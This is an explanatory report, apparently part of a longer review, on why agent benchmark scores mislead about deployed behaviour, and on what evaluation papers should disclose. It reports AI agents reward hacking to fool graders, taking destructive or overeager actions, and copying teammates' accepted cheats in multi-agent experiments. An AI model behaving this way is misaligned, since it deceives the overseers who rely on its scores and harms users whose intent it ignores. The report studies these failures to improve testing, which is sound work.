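Agents also perform differently in deployment because ordinary users' requests are less complete than a benchmark's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wants, and that most feedback on it was negative. A test that states its goal exactly, or rewards an agent for discovering the rules of a game, would not reveal this weakness.

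Mowshowitz also warns of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score from a grader) by the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz is concerned with work that an AI grader scores highly but that doesn't match what the user intended, and Gray Swan's 25 scenarios may contain little of that. The feedback comes from people who chose to comment, so it can't be used to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to test a model on unclear requests before relying on the 0.8% figure.

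Collections of user complaints are larger but have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model sorted them into categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.0% as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uses went well. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, so a reader cannot compare it with Gray Swan's rates, which are shares of runs. The collection is more useful for choosing what to test. It has about seven times as many reports of overeagerness as of reward hacking, and a grader that checks only whether the task is finished would miss most cases of overeagerness.

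Companies also increasingly use agents in groups, while most benchmarks test them alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

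The effect carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, versus 2% of the others.

A low cheating rate in a test of single agents is therefore weak evidence that a team of the same agents will rarely cheat. Because Vaid changed only what the agents saw, the experiments are good evidence that exposure caused the cheating. They are weaker evidence of how common the effect is across models, because the 20,111 agents were copies of only six models. Running more copies of those six would not show how other models behave.

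### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

A reader can allow for these differences only if the people who ran the test describe what they ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not decide which to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had also changed in the meantime.

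They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully each described its tests. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena, and four introduced older tests of language models. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas:

| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
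| Model and its settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost, so readers cannot tell whether a score came from a single attempt or the best of a thousand. None fully described its harness either, mainly because they did not identify the exact version of the test computer's software. Researchers distribute this software as a package with a label such as "latest", and the same label can later point to a different package. A digest, a long number computed from the package's contents, would identify exactly one version.

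The agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness area, which the older tests don't have. That is above the agent papers' overall average, and leaving that area out would lower the average to 0.36. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figures therefore don't support their suggestion that the harness area pulls the average down. Cost and the description of failures account for more of the difference between the agent papers and the older tests.

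One person scored each paper in the audit once, and had only the abstract and the project's website for two of the agent papers. Twelve papers are too few to represent the whole field, and because these twelve introduced benchmarks, they do not show how fully companies describe their tests when they launch a model today. A low score means that a paper leaves out details, not that its results are wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and recommend that harnesses record the settings automatically.

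Good disclosure of a test setup can be short. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* describes its setup in five short points. It names Claude Code version 2.1.96 and the model Claude Opus 4.7, which the alias "opus" selects in that version. It also lists the tools and states that permission checks were off and that each task began in a fresh session. Readers who want to apply the results can compare each point with their own system.

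### What a study should state about its models

The areas in the audit would let another researcher repeat a test. Applying the results to other models and to deployed systems takes more, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi's list does not cover how researchers chose the models or which safeguards were active. A study that others can apply would state:

- **Choice of models:** why the researchers picked these models, which developers they come from, and which models they tested but left out.
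- **Version and dates:** the exact version of each model, not just its alias, and when the runs took place.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the instructions it gives, its limits on time and steps, how it handles long conversations, and a digest of the test computer's software.
- **Tools and permissions:** what the agent could reach, and whether anyone had to approve its actions.
- **Effort and attempts:** the reasoning setting, the number of attempts at each task, the rule for combining them, and the cost.
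- **Safeguards:** which ones were on, and whether any request went to a different model.
- **Users and other agents:** who or what gave the instructions, and whether the agent could see other agents' work.
- **Separate results:** a score for each model in each setup, so that readers can repeat the analysis without any one of them.

With these details, the office company could report that one dated version of a model passed 60% of the 200 tasks in November, running in its own harness at high effort, with safeguards on and no human approval. A firm that uses the same version but requires an employee to approve every email would know that it still needs to test the effect of that approval step.
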